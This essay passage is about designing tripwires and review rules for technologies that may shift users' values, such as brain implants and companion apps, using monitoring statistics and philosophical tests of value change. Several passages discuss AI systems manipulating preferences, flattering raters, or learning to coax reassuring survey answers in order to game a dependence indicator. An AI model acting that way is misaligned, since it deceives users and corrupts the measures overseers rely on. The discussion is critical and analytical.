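A controlled trial is better evidence than anything available on how brain stimulation affects personality. Still, most people can tell whether they have taken a psychedelic, so a placebo doesn't remove the influence of expectations, and someone who expects a revelation may be more inclined to report one.

*On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*, a commentary, reports that a later study by Nayak and colleagues found little or no change in such beliefs. The commentary contrasts this with earlier cross-sectional research, which compares people at a single point in time. This difference in study design can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Timmermann and colleagues had also followed the same people over time. A tripwire based on a questionnaire about metaphysics could therefore have fired after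 the first results but not after the later ones. It would also have measured beliefs about what exists, and a person can give up physicalism without caring any more or less about her family, money or strangers.

### Small numbers and no healthy users

If none of Neuralink's first 21 users had developed a compulsion, the true rate could still be as high as 13 percent. At that rate, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no cases among 21 people. In the largest study, 14 percent of patients who took an agonist without levodopa had compulsions. So a side effect nearly as common as those compulsions, which doctors took a decade to warn about, could be absent from the first 21 users.

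It is hard to know how the medical results would apply to healthy people. Parkinson's damages the dopamine system, so a healthy brain might react less to the same stimulation, or it might react more because it has more working cells to stimulate. Relief from tremor could also change a patient's mood and ambitions even if the current did not directly affect motivation. Bublitz and colleagues add that few studies have examined the subjective experience of people who use neurotechnology outside a clinic. They conclude that this lack of evidence does not show that the technology is harmless. It does not show harm either, and nobody can apply the 17 percent figure for a drug to an implant in a different part of the brain.

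### Signs that a tripwire for implants could use

A new compulsion would be the most useful sign, because it is specific enough to ask about and leaves evidence. An interviewer can ask whether someone has started gambling or run up debts, and bank statements can confirm the answer if the person agrees to share them. The interviews would have to take place on fixed dates, starting before the operation, because waiting for complaints produced only six reports in the UK.

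Each user could also name somebody who knows her well to report changes in her motives. The leaflet for ropinirole already advises patients to tell their doctor if they or their family notice urges that are "unusual for you". Comparing each person with her own usual behaviour suits motives better than a single standard for everyone, since a weekly poker game is no sign of change in a man who has always played. The operator should record the user's and the relative's accounts separately, because averaging them would let a user's denial cancel out a relative's alarm. Relatives make mistakes too, and some will object to a change that the user wanted, such as greater confidence in arguments with them.

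A third sign is that the change follows the dose or settings. Agonists came under suspicion partly because gambling began soon after dose increases and faded after reductions. An implant can log its settings to the minute, so researchers could look for the same pattern without relying on anyone's memory. With consent, they could also raise or lower the stimulation at random times without telling the user or the relative which. If the urges rose and fell with the current, illness and expectation would no longer be plausible explanations.

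Some cases will occur even without the technology. In Weintraub's study, 7 percent of the patients who were not taking a dopamine agonist had an impulse control disorder, and healthy people gamble and overspend too. So the operator should count only the cases above the rate in a waiting-list group.

General personality scores would be much less useful, because they also changed in patients without electrodes. A lasting loss of persistence might still justify a closer look if relatives noticed it too, because apathy doesn't produce visible evidence such as debts, and a person who has stopped caring may not think to complain.

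## Setting a threshold that fires in time and not too often

Once interviews or surveys have produced a number, somebody has to decide how high it must be to start a pause. Raising the threshold stops fewer harmless products but leaves more harmful ones on sale. Measurements are noisy, so no threshold avoids both errors.

Suppose regulators check 1,000 products, 20 of which harm their users' values. Their test flags 80 percent of the harmful products and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones.

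| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **Harmless** | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| **Total** | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms are right, about one in four, because there are 49 harmless products for every harmful one, even though the test is fairly accurate. If 200 of the 1,000 products were harmful, the same test would give 160 true alarms and 40 false ones, so four in five would be right. The regulators therefore need a rough idea of how common the harm is before they can tell how likely an alarm is to be right, and nobody has one for changes in values.

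Regulators could test the flagged products again and pause only those that fail twice. If the two tests were independent, this would leave about 13 true alarms and 2 false ones, but the regulators would miss 7 of the 20 harmful products instead of 4. In practice the gain would be smaller, because users who misunderstand a question once will probably misunderstand it again.

Whether one right alarm in four is good enough depends on how bad each kind of error is. Pausing after every alarm would mean about three needless pauses for each justified one, so it makes sense only if leaving a harmful product on sale is more than three times as bad as a needless pause. That is easy to believe for a brain implant but less obvious for an app update.

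### Checking every month

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a harmless product has a 5 percent chance of failing each monthly test, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

To bring this back down to 5 percent, each monthly test would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.4 percent.

The problem is milder when researchers keep adding data to one study, because each look reuses data from earlier looks. For randomised tests on online users, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports that a nominal 5 percent error rate rises above 8 percent with two looks and to about 11 percent with four, compared with 19 percent for four independent tests.

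Medical researchers face the same problem when they look at a trial's results before it ends. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a treatment that had no effect. With 143 people in each group, 45 had recovered in one group and 29 in the other, a difference that would normally count as statistically significant (p = 0.042). By the end the gap was still 16 people, but the groups were much larger, so the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.212).

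To avoid stopping too soon, researchers fix a stopping boundary in advance, which says how strong the evidence must be at each look. They measure the evidence by z, the difference between the groups divided by its margin of random error. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the O'Brien-Fleming rule, named after two statisticians, as stopping at look k if

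zₖ ≥ c / √Iₖ

Here Iₖ is the amount of information collected so far, and c is a constant chosen to keep the overall false-alarm rate at the desired level. With five evenly spaced looks, z must be more than twice as large at the first look as at the last. Pocock's rule requires the same z at every look, and Peto's requires a very high z until the final look. The table gives the p-value needed to stop under each rule, for an overall false-alarm rate of about 5 percent.

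| Look | O'Brien-Fleming | Pocock | Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000005 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.016 | 0.05 |

Researchers use such boundaries for harm as well as benefit. *To continue or not to continue?* is the plan for a trial of whether people should stay on antipsychotic drugs after a first psychosis. It allows the trial to stop if either option is markedly worse, with a threshold of p < 0.0021 after one year or p < 0.0105 after three.

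Unlike a trial, which ends, a tripwire may stay in place for as long as a product is on sale. If the regulator allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 40 percent. Tripwires also differ from trials in when stopping is most useful. O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires the strongest evidence at the start, when results are least stable, but an early pause costs the operator least and protects the most future users. Pocock's rule may therefore suit a new product better, even though it makes an early false alarm more likely.

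### Running totals for slow drift

A small, steady change can stay below a monthly threshold for years. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until they amount to something. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university course slides, gives the formula for detecting a rise:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + Zₙ − k)

Zₙ is how far the latest reading lies above its expected value, in units of the readings' normal variation. Subtracting a small constant, k, each time keeps random noise from building up. k works best at half the size of the shift one wants to detect. An alarm goes off when the total, S, exceeds a threshold, h. Because S can't fall below zero, an operator can't use a run of good years to offset later bad ones.

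Bourazas generates 20 readings and raises their true average by about 0.45 units after the tenth. No reading reaches 3, the usual limit for an alarm based on a single reading. A running total adds up the readings after subtracting k = 0.25 from each, and the alarm goes off when the total passes h = 5.597. The total is 1.57 after the tenth reading. The next three readings are 2.09, 0.99 and 2.90, which bring it to 3.40, 4.14 and 6.79, so the alarm goes off at the thirteenth reading.

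That was lucky, because the readings after the shift averaged about 1.4, three times what the shift alone would produce. A shift of this size would normally take about 22 readings to detect, based on an approximation in the same slides. A rule that used only the latest reading, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about 60.

If the readings are monthly, the choice of h works out as follows:

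| Threshold (h) | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3.340 | 50 months | 12 months |
| 4.418 | 100 months | 17 months |
| 5.597 | 200 months | 22 months |
| 7.267 | 500 months | 30 months |
| 8.585 | 1,000 months | 37 months |

False alarms become 20 times rarer from the top row to the bottom, while detection takes about three times as long.

These figures assume that each reading is independent of the last. If half of each month's deviation carries over into the next, a chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 readings gives one every 38, according to Bourazas. Monthly surveys of the same people could easily show this kind of carryover. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from earlier ones and add up only the prediction errors. Ignoring known outside influences also made false alarms more frequent in one scenario in *Risk-adjusted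 zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data*, with one every 270 to 300 readings instead of every 400. For values, the outside influence might be an election or a recession, and subtracting the change in a comparison group would remove much of its effect.

A national alert system has monitored deaths in English hospitals since 2007. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues describe it in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (2018). It covers 122 diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts, with a separate chart for each combination, which makes more than 16,000 charts. Its designers worried that frequent false alarms would erode confidence, so they gave each chart only a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm per year. With so many charts, chance alone could still have produced up to 49 of the 255 alerts over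 three years, or 19 percent. A regulator who monitored many apps, each in several countries and age groups, would have the same problem.

A release condition should require more than a return below the threshold, because an indicator will often fall after a pause that achieved nothing. In the nine months after the hospital alerts, the death rate, adjusted for the kind of patients treated, fell by 61 percent. But the average number of deaths had already fallen from 3.77 a month to 2.49 in the first three months, about as long as the alert letters typically took to arrive. Cecil and colleagues suggest that some hospitals may have acted on their own figures, and that some of the fall may be regression to the mean, since an alert follows a period of unusually high deaths.

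### How many people a survey needs

The smaller the shift, the more people researchers need to detect it. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the approximate number in each of two groups, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of size d at the usual 5 percent error rate:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

For d = 0.1, this is about 1,570 people per group. (The more exact table in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test* has 1,568.) A shift of 0.1 would move someone from the middle of a group to above about 54 percent of it. That is too small to notice in a friend but could matter across a country.

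Detecting a shift half the size requires four times as many people. American opinion on same-sex marriage moved by roughly 0.05 standard deviations a year, and detecting one year of change at that rate would take about 6,300 people per group.

Even 1,570 people per group is a low estimate for a tripwire, because a real shift of 0.1 would still go undetected one time in five. Testing a new sample every month while keeping the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5 percent requires a stricter error rate for each test, which raises the number to about 2,700 people per group every month. A large chatbot company could survey that many people, but a start-up with 2,000 users couldn't, even if it surveyed all of them.

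### Collingridge's dilemma

A regulator that waits longer gets better evidence, but the product spreads in the meantime. If the number of users doubles every six months and a chart takes 22 months to detect a shift, the product will have about 13 times as many users by then as when the shift began.

David Collingridge described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that people can control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harm to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that people know too little early on because new technologies are still changing shape, and their effects become evident only as people adopt them and build them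 into social and economic life.

Setting a threshold in advance settles how regulators will respond to evidence, but it doesn't get them that evidence any sooner. And if a product has become hard to give up, even a tripwire that fires on time may lead to a pause that nobody is willing to enforce.

Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the Collingridge dilemma often neglect his remedies. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to keep several options open, prefer technologies whose mistakes they can correct, and manage entrenchment, in which a technology becomes hard to replace. For a companion app, this might mean letting users take their conversation history to another service, or forbidding schools to make the app compulsory. Such measures make a late alarm more useful, and regulators can take them without knowing whether the app changes anyone's values.

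### Keeping some people unexposed

Once nearly everyone uses a technology, there is no good comparison group for its users. The few people who still refuse it are probably unusual in other ways, so their values are a poor guide to what users' values would have been without it. The lack of a comparison can also make an ordinary number look alarming, as with the similarity scores in the "Artificial Hivemind" study.

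An operator can prevent this by keeping a holdout group, a random set of people who don't get the product or a new feature while others do. In a service with a million users, a holdout of 1,570 is only about 0.16 percent, and researchers can survey an equal number of users with access. A holdout is easiest for a single feature, such as a companion's memory of past conversations, because the people held back still have the rest of the app.

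Withholding a whole product is harder because people can use a rival. If 40 percent of the holdout group use a rival app with the same effect, a true shift of 0.1 will show up as a difference of only 0.06, and researchers will need about 4,400 people per group instead of 1,570. People in the holdout group may also pick up changed values from friends who use the app, which would make the comparison understate the app's effect.

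A staged release deals with the influence of friends by giving the app to whole towns at a time. The operator would launch the app first in randomly chosen towns and compare them with the rest. But people in the same town tend to resemble one another, so each extra person questioned there adds less information. If 2 percent of the variation in people's answers comes from differences between towns, and researchers question 100 people in each, they need about three times as many people as they would without this resemblance.

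The comparison ends when the last towns get the product. If lasting values take three years to change, each stage would have to be at least that long, and the release would begin to look like a moratorium for the towns at the end of the queue. A shorter delay could still detect dependence and shifts in attitude. Residents of the last towns might reasonably object to waiting for something useful, though a random order is fairer than serving the richest towns first.

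### Differences between nations as a yardstick

Even with a good comparison group, somebody has to decide how large a shift is too large. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations means little to most legislators. One solution is to express the threshold in terms of existing differences between people.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, used such a yardstick to compare AI models with people. They put 150,000 questions to each of 106 language models and placed the answers on Schwartz's ten values, alongside those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, takes account of both the average and the spread of a group's answers. For a single value, and assuming bell curves, it is

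W² = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

The largest distance between two countries was 0.484, and most of the models were further than that from every country. Differences in averages made up about 92 percent of the squared gap.

A regulator could apply the method to people by setting the threshold at, say, a tenth of the largest gap between nations. The measure would also detect some homogenization of preferences. If users' average score on a value moved by 0.3 while the standard deviation fell from 1.0 to 0.6, W would be 0.5, which is larger than the change in the average alone.

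The largest gap is an unreliable benchmark, however, because it depends on two extreme countries, and adding another country to the survey can only increase it. A typical gap between neighbouring countries would be more stable. The figure of 0.484 is also specific to one survey and one way of converting its questions into Schwartz's values, so it can't be applied to the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Like Cohen's d, a gap between nations doesn't include time, so a change a tenth that size could be dramatic over a year but ordinary over a generation. The change in the same people over ten years, as measured in long-running panel studies, would be a better benchmark for a speed limit.

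None of these anchors shows whether a change is harmful, but they do make the threshold less arbitrary.

### When companies manage the measure

A penalty for crossing a threshold gives a company a reason to improve the number by any means available. Suppose the companion app's operator surveys 2,000 users and finds that 70, or 3.5 percent, meet the test for dependence, which puts it above the 3 percent threshold. If it had first moved 15 of those 70 to a "premium" version that the survey doesn't cover, it would have found 55 among 1,985, or 2.8 percent, without making anyone less dependent.

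An indicator can become misleading even if no employee is dishonest. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that social media algorithms go wrong because they are so good at maximising clicks and viewing time, which are biased signs of what people want. Better predictions don't help if the target is wrong. A dependence score could become another such target if an operator trained its chatbot to lower it. The chatbot might learn to make users less dependent, or it might learn to persuade them to give reassuring answers when their dependence is measured. Operators should therefore keep the indicator out of training. Lerman similarly concludes that adding terms for things like stable preferences to a system's goal won't protect them, and that they need limits on the system itself.

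Gaming can be hard to tell apart from honest correction, as the hospital alerts show. The system compares actual deaths with the number expected given patients' ages and other illnesses. A hospital that records more of those illnesses will raise its expected deaths and may avoid an alert without treating anyone better. But its old records may have been incomplete. In Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, half of the investigations into alerts found problems with how hospitals had coded their data.

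An independent body could draw the sample and ask the questions, so that the operator couldn't choose who answers. It could also use more than one kind of evidence, because an operator that can coach users' answers may find it harder to influence what the users' relatives report. Secrecy would help too, but a tripwire is supposed to be a rule that everyone knows in advance. A reasonable compromise is to publish the definition of harm, the baseline and the threshold, but keep the survey dates and some of the questions confidential.

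### An automatic pause or a compulsory review

When the indicator crosses the threshold, the rule could pause the product automatically or only require someone to review the evidence. In medicine, the usual choice is review. Ciolino and colleagues argue that stopping rules should generally not bind the independent board that monitors a trial, because the board should weigh the result against everything else it knows. *Evaluation of the protective efficacy of a spatial repellent*, the plan for a malaria trial in Kenya, allows the study to continue even if an early result crosses the stopping threshold.

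An alarm doesn't show what caused it, which is one reason to review it before pausing a product. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* notes that a signal does not necessarily mean care has got worse, and that every investigation should begin by checking the data. A review can also remove many of the false alarms in the example of 1,000 products. If reviewers confirmed 90 percent of the 16 true alarms and dismissed 80 percent of the 49 false ones, about 14 harmful products and 10 harmless ones would be paused. Nearly three in five pauses would then be justified, compared with about one in four if every alarm triggered a pause.

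The hospital system is a review trigger, and its record is mixed. Cecil and colleagues examined 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013, of which the regulator pursued 154. In 69 percent of those, the hospitals found care that could be improved, and in 25 percent they thought failings might have affected patients. The findings are useful, but the hospitals were investigating themselves, and reviewers who read patients' notes carefully might find something to improve even at a hospital without an alert.

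The process was slow and left a lot to the regulator's discretion. A letter typically went out 15 weeks after the deaths crossed the threshold, and the regulator typically closed the case 23 weeks after that. For 62 percent of the alerts, the researchers found no information on why the regulator had pursued or dropped the case. If a companion app's operator could keep enrolling users for nine months and then have its case dropped without a stated reason, the threshold would not restrain it much.

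An automatic pause avoids the delay and the lobbying, but it works well only if false alarms are rare or a pause does little harm. It makes most sense for new brain implants, since a healthy buyer loses little by waiting a few months and an operation is hard to undo. For software, a rule could have two thresholds. Crossing the lower one would start a review with a deadline of, say, 60 days, and enrolment would stop at the deadline unless the trigger holder published reasons for letting it continue. Crossing the higher one, set where false alarms are very unlikely, would stop enrolment at once and then start a review.

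## Who can judge when the technology has changed the judges?

After an alarm, reviewers have to decide whether the change in values that triggered it is acceptable. By then they may have used the product for years. If it has changed what they care about, they may judge the change by their new values. Even perfect surveys would not solve this self-reference problem, because reviewers can agree on exactly how much people's values have changed and still disagree about whether the change was good.

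The argument has seven steps:

1. Nobody can call a change in values good or bad without relying on some values.
2. People normally rely on the values they hold at the time.
3. So once a technology has changed a woman's values from A to B, she will judge the change by B.
4. People who hold B will tend to approve of having come to hold B, whether or not the change was a good one.
5. Her approval is therefore weak evidence that the change was good.
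6. People who still hold A will tend to disapprove for the same kind of reason, so their disapproval is weak evidence that it was bad.
7. If nearly everyone uses the technology, hardly anyone who holds A is left to object, and the change will look acceptable by default.

Step 4 is the easiest to doubt, because people often regret how they have changed. The Parkinson's patients who were ashamed of their gambling still judged it by values the drug had not changed. Similarly, a woman who has come to care less about her friends may still care about honesty, and be furious to learn that the app had deceived her about them. The problem is therefore worst when a technology changes the values its users would need to criticise it.

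Without step 6, the argument would simply favour whatever people valued first, which is the bias that the reversal test is meant to expose.

### One change, two verdicts

Let U_A(x) be how good a life x is by values A, and U_B(x) how good it is by values B. Suppose a technology changes someone's values from A to B and her life from x to y. The change is bad by A and good by B if

U_A(y) < U_A(x) and U_B(y) > U_B(x)

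For the woman with the companion app, the scores out of 100 might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Life with friends | Life with the companion |
|---|---|---|
| **By her old values (A)** | 60 | 40 |
| **By her new values (B)** | 50 | 70 |

The change makes her life 20 points worse measured by A and 20 points better measured by B. If a reviewer asks her before she installs the app, she will say that such a life would be bad for her, but two years later she will say the opposite. She may be sincere and well informed both times.

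Many changes don't cause this conflict. Learning to read, for example, is good by almost anyone's values, both before and after. The conflict can also run the other way, when a person's old values favor a change that their new values reject. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will dislike the life once he has it.

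### Asking people afterwards

Kanwal and Tran's reflective-endorsement test asks people to look back. A course of events, τ, passes if

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and D is her dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by those preferences. D is high if she would rather have had some readily available alternative. The rule allows dissatisfaction up to ε.

A manipulation can pass this test once it is complete, even if it would have failed partway through. D is the number of points by which the alternative beats the life the woman got, or zero if it doesn't score higher. Once the app has changed her completely, she scores life with the companion at 70 and life with friends at 50, so D is zero and the app passes. If it had moved her only a third of the way from A to B, she would score life with the companion at 50 and life with friends at about 57. D would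 then be 7, and with a tolerance of 5 the app would fail.

Carroll and colleagues criticise a similar rule, under which an AI system tries to get people to rate events as highly as possible by the preferences they end up with. They call this rule a "carte blanche" for influence. They think the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles it, which would help explain why chatbots flatter the people who rate them.

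Kanwal and Tran also limit influence and factual error, and those limits might still stop the app. They mention that one could require endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment, but this would help only if the period began before the app had changed her.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster gave another reason to distrust contentment. The title comes from the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when people stop wanting what they can't have, through a process they don't control and may not notice. The woman's evenings with the companion may have driven her friends away, and she may then have decided that friends were never worth the trouble. If so, her contentment is weak evidence in the app's favour.

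But adaptive preferences can also predate the technology. A woman in 1950 might not have wanted a career because none was open to her. If the contraceptive pill later made one possible and she came to want it, her earlier contentment is more suspect than her later desire.

### Asking them beforehand

L. A. Paul explains in *Transformative Experience* (2014) why people may be poor judges of a change they have not been through. Some experiences teach a person what something is like, which nobody could have told her, and also change what she cares about. Having a child is a common example. Someone who decides by her present values lacks information that she can get only by going ahead.

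This doesn't make the later self a good judge. In Paul's best-known example, people who have become vampires all recommend it, but their enthusiasm may only be an effect of becoming vampires. The earlier self may not know how a companion's affection would feel, but she can find out whether regular users see their friends less.

Earlier values can also be harmful. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. A chatbot trained to satisfy those preferences would encourage the patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

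Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a compromise. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, a rational choice follows a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose the woman will live to 80, and her values in each year count equally. Without the app she holds A all her life, so a life with friends scores 60. If she installs the app at 40, life with the companion scores

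0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 70 = 55

so she should leave it alone. If she installs it at 20, the score is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 70 = 62.5, and she should go ahead. Equal weights therefore favour products that change people young, which many parents would find alarming.

Pettigrew's approach allows unequal weights, but someone has to choose them, and the choice may depend on whether that person holds A or B. The scores also need a common scale. If the app only made the woman easier to please, so that she rated everything 15 points higher, installing it at 40 would also score 62.5.

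### Giving every set of values a veto

Instead of adding up the scores, one can allow a change only if no set of values counts against it. Carroll and colleagues work this out with a model in which an AI system's actions can alter both the world and a person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own way of scoring what happens.

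In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob now scores the theories at −100, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores them at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that adds up Bob's scores at each moment will convert him, because over three steps that gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

The researchers compare eight rules about whose scores should count, and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One cautious requirement is "unambiguous desirability". A policy π meets it if

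EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π when someone in state θ judges all of it. The condition covers every state the person could reach, including those she never enters.

Converting Bob fails the test because he objects to it now. The rule only checks whether a policy is worse than doing nothing, so doing nothing always passes, even though Bob the conspiracy theorist would hate it.

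The more sets of values must favour a policy, the fewer policies qualify. If each of ten sets had an 80 percent chance of favouring a policy, and the chances were independent, all ten would favour it only about 11 percent of the time. Because the rule covers every reachable state, a possible future self with terrible values could veto an excellent policy. Carroll and colleagues concede that doing nothing may often be the only option left. They suggest that designers in such cases should consider whether to build the system at all.

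Carroll and colleagues use a world without the system as their baseline. Withdrawing a product already on sale would come closest to that, but withdrawal is a drastic intervention to someone who has organised her life around the product.

We can't settle who is right about Bob mathematically. If the example were about exercise instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob hated exercise until he was fit and then loved it, the scores could be identical, but many people would then want the system to go ahead.

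### The patient who chose a psychiatric ward

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man who had received deep brain stimulation for advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after the operation, the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors in the Netherlands adjusted the stimulation, his judgement returned, but he could no longer leave his bed. No setting gave him both a clear mind and acceptable movement, so the doctors had to decide in which state to consult him.

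The patient could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move. The doctors considered him competent when he was not being stimulated, so they asked him to choose then. He chose the ward, and they had him legally committed there.

While unstimulated and clear-minded, the patient approved of a life in which he would be unable to make such decisions. Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, interprets this as a choice of the lesser evil, in which the patient accepted the mania to get relief from his immobility. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he might have felt more authentic when stimulated, but *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls her reading speculative because it isn't based on anything the patient said.

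His choice was not neutral between the two states, because he was suffering from immobility and not from mania when he made it. By then he had also lived with stimulation for three years, and nobody knows whether he would have made the same choice before the operation. The doctors controlled the stimulator, and whoever sets the current also decides which state the patient is in when he chooses.

Glannon compares the decision to an advance directive, in which a competent person gives instructions for a time when she no longer is. But the man's choice made him incompetent at once, and the doctors could reverse this by stopping the stimulation. Glannon concludes that they had to later offer to stop it and ask him again. If, while competent, he declined any future reassessment, they would have to respect that.

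In a later article, *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) argue that a change in someone's values or sense of self is not in itself a problem, since divorce or widowhood can cause one too. They think it matters more whether patients experience the change as disruptive or liberating. This test is sensible when an illness such as anorexia had distorted the earlier values. But it is close to reflective endorsement, and an implant that made patients pleased with everything would easily pass it.

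### Binding rules made beforehand

Some psychiatric patients can already bind their later selves. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, someone with a condition such as bipolar disorder consents in advance to compulsory treatment in a future crisis. She cannot revoke it during such a crisis (*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*). Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*). Supporters believe they can increase the autonomy of people with severe episodic illness (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*).

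A tripwire that legislators set before a product's launch only partly resembles a Ulysses contract. People with bipolar disorder usually recover between episodes and can then say whether the directive was a good idea. Someone whose values have permanently changed never returns to their earlier values to make that judgment. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that contracts for these patients usually apply when the patient is most likely legally competent. The companion app's users are most likely competent too, so a regulator needs a better reason to overrule them than that they would once have disagreed.

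Binding rules fail if the earlier values were worse. A rule from 1950 that protected women's contentment with staying at home would have protected an injustice. Binding rules also fail if nearly everyone was using the technology before anyone wrote the rules.

Renewing the rule every few years only partly solves the problem. Carroll and colleagues note that retraining a system on Bob's latest preferences wouldn't free him, because as a conspiracy theorist he would ask for more of the same. Legislators who have grown to love a product might likewise renew a weak rule and repeal a strict one. It is safer to require them to hold a review and hear certain evidence than to require a particular verdict.

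### Unexposed juries

A jury of people who have never used the product, perhaps drawn from a holdout group, could judge the change without having undergone it. No one appears to have published a proposal for such juries.

Jurors who haven't used the technology don't know what the experience is like, which is the weakness Paul describes. Users could testify, but the jurors would have to decide how far to trust testimony that the product may have shaped. This seems manageable for a companion app, since jurors know what friendship and loneliness are. They would have more trouble with an implant that produced a feeling only its users had ever had.

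Jurors who haven't been exposed to a technology still have their older prejudices. In 1965, jurors who had never used the pill might have condemned the change in sexual morality because they shared the morality of the time. Including jurors from several countries or generations would help a little.

If everyone uses the product, no non-users are left to serve as a jury. Even before then, non-users may have picked up the new values from their friends. Keeping a few places without the product would only delay the problem, because children there would still grow up in a country that the product has changed.

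### Judging during a break from use

A user could also stop for a while and then judge, as the Dutch patient did. This works even if everyone uses the technology, because each person provides her own comparison. It only works if the effect ends when the use does. *No going back?* (Pugh, 2019) distinguishes changes that are merely temporary from those whose end someone can control. Patients can control when many effects of deep brain stimulation end, so they can reconsider their treatment repeatedly.

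Other effects may persist. Pugh cites research in which some patients with movement disorders still moved better after the stimulation stopped. They had received it for more than four and a half years, whereas an earlier study found no similar persistence after six months of stimulation. If changed motives can persist as these improvements in movement did, a break in the first year will be much more informative than one in the fifth. And if the companion app has changed the woman's lasting values, she will still hold B after a month without it.

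The break can also distort her judgement. A user in withdrawal may say anything that gets the app back. Waiting until the distress passes would help her, but it would not have helped the Dutch patient, whose immobility would have continued.

People sometimes judge worse without the technology than with it. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* argues that severe depression undermines autonomy, so deep brain stimulation is more likely to restore a patient's ability to govern her own life than to damage it. If her doctors switched the stimulator off before asking whether she wanted to continue, her answer might reflect the depression rather than her own judgment.

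### Agreement from earlier and later selves

The operator could ask new users which changes in themselves they would welcome, and leave the answers with an independent body. Years later, the same people would say what they think of the changes that occurred. A change would be acceptable only if they had welcomed it beforehand and still approved of it. This test would reject the companion app in the example because of the woman's earlier answer, and the poet's career because of his later one. It is less restrictive than Carroll and colleagues' criterion because only the user's earlier and later selves, both of which actually exist, can veto a change.

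Requiring a person's approval both before and after a change still lets people with bad values veto an improvement. A man who despises immigrants wouldn't agree in advance to become more tolerant. Someone whom a technology has already changed for the worse could also refuse to have the change reversed. Bob is now a conspiracy theorist, so any attempt to help him would need the conspiracy theorist's approval first. An answer given beforehand may also mean little if the user couldn't imagine the change.

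If everyone has used a product for years and nobody recorded their earlier views, half of the evidence is missing. Old surveys of people's values could partly replace the missing half, but they cover whole populations and included no questions about which changes people would welcome.

If a veto leads to a pause, the two selves may still disagree when the pause is due to end, so the rule also has to specify what happens then.

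### Judging the process instead of the result

People who disagree about A and B may still agree that nobody should bring about the change by lying. In *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change*, Nora Ammann starts from the fact that people's values can be changed and asks which changes are legitimate. One answer along these lines is to check whether the person could understand what was happening to her, influence it and get out.

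Kanwal and Tran's rule about factual error is an example of a process test. For every belief b that shapes what someone wants, the expected error must not grow from one step to the next:

E[error(b at step t + 1)] ≤ error(b at step t)

The rule applies only to errors of fact, not to moral disagreements. An app can fail it even if its users are perfectly happy afterwards, whereas the same app would pass a test of reflective endorsement.

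This remedy handles bad earlier values best, because it lets people abandon them by honest means. However, it would rule out a lie that made someone kinder and allow an honest conversation that made someone crueller. It is also hard to apply to implants, which can change values without working through beliefs.

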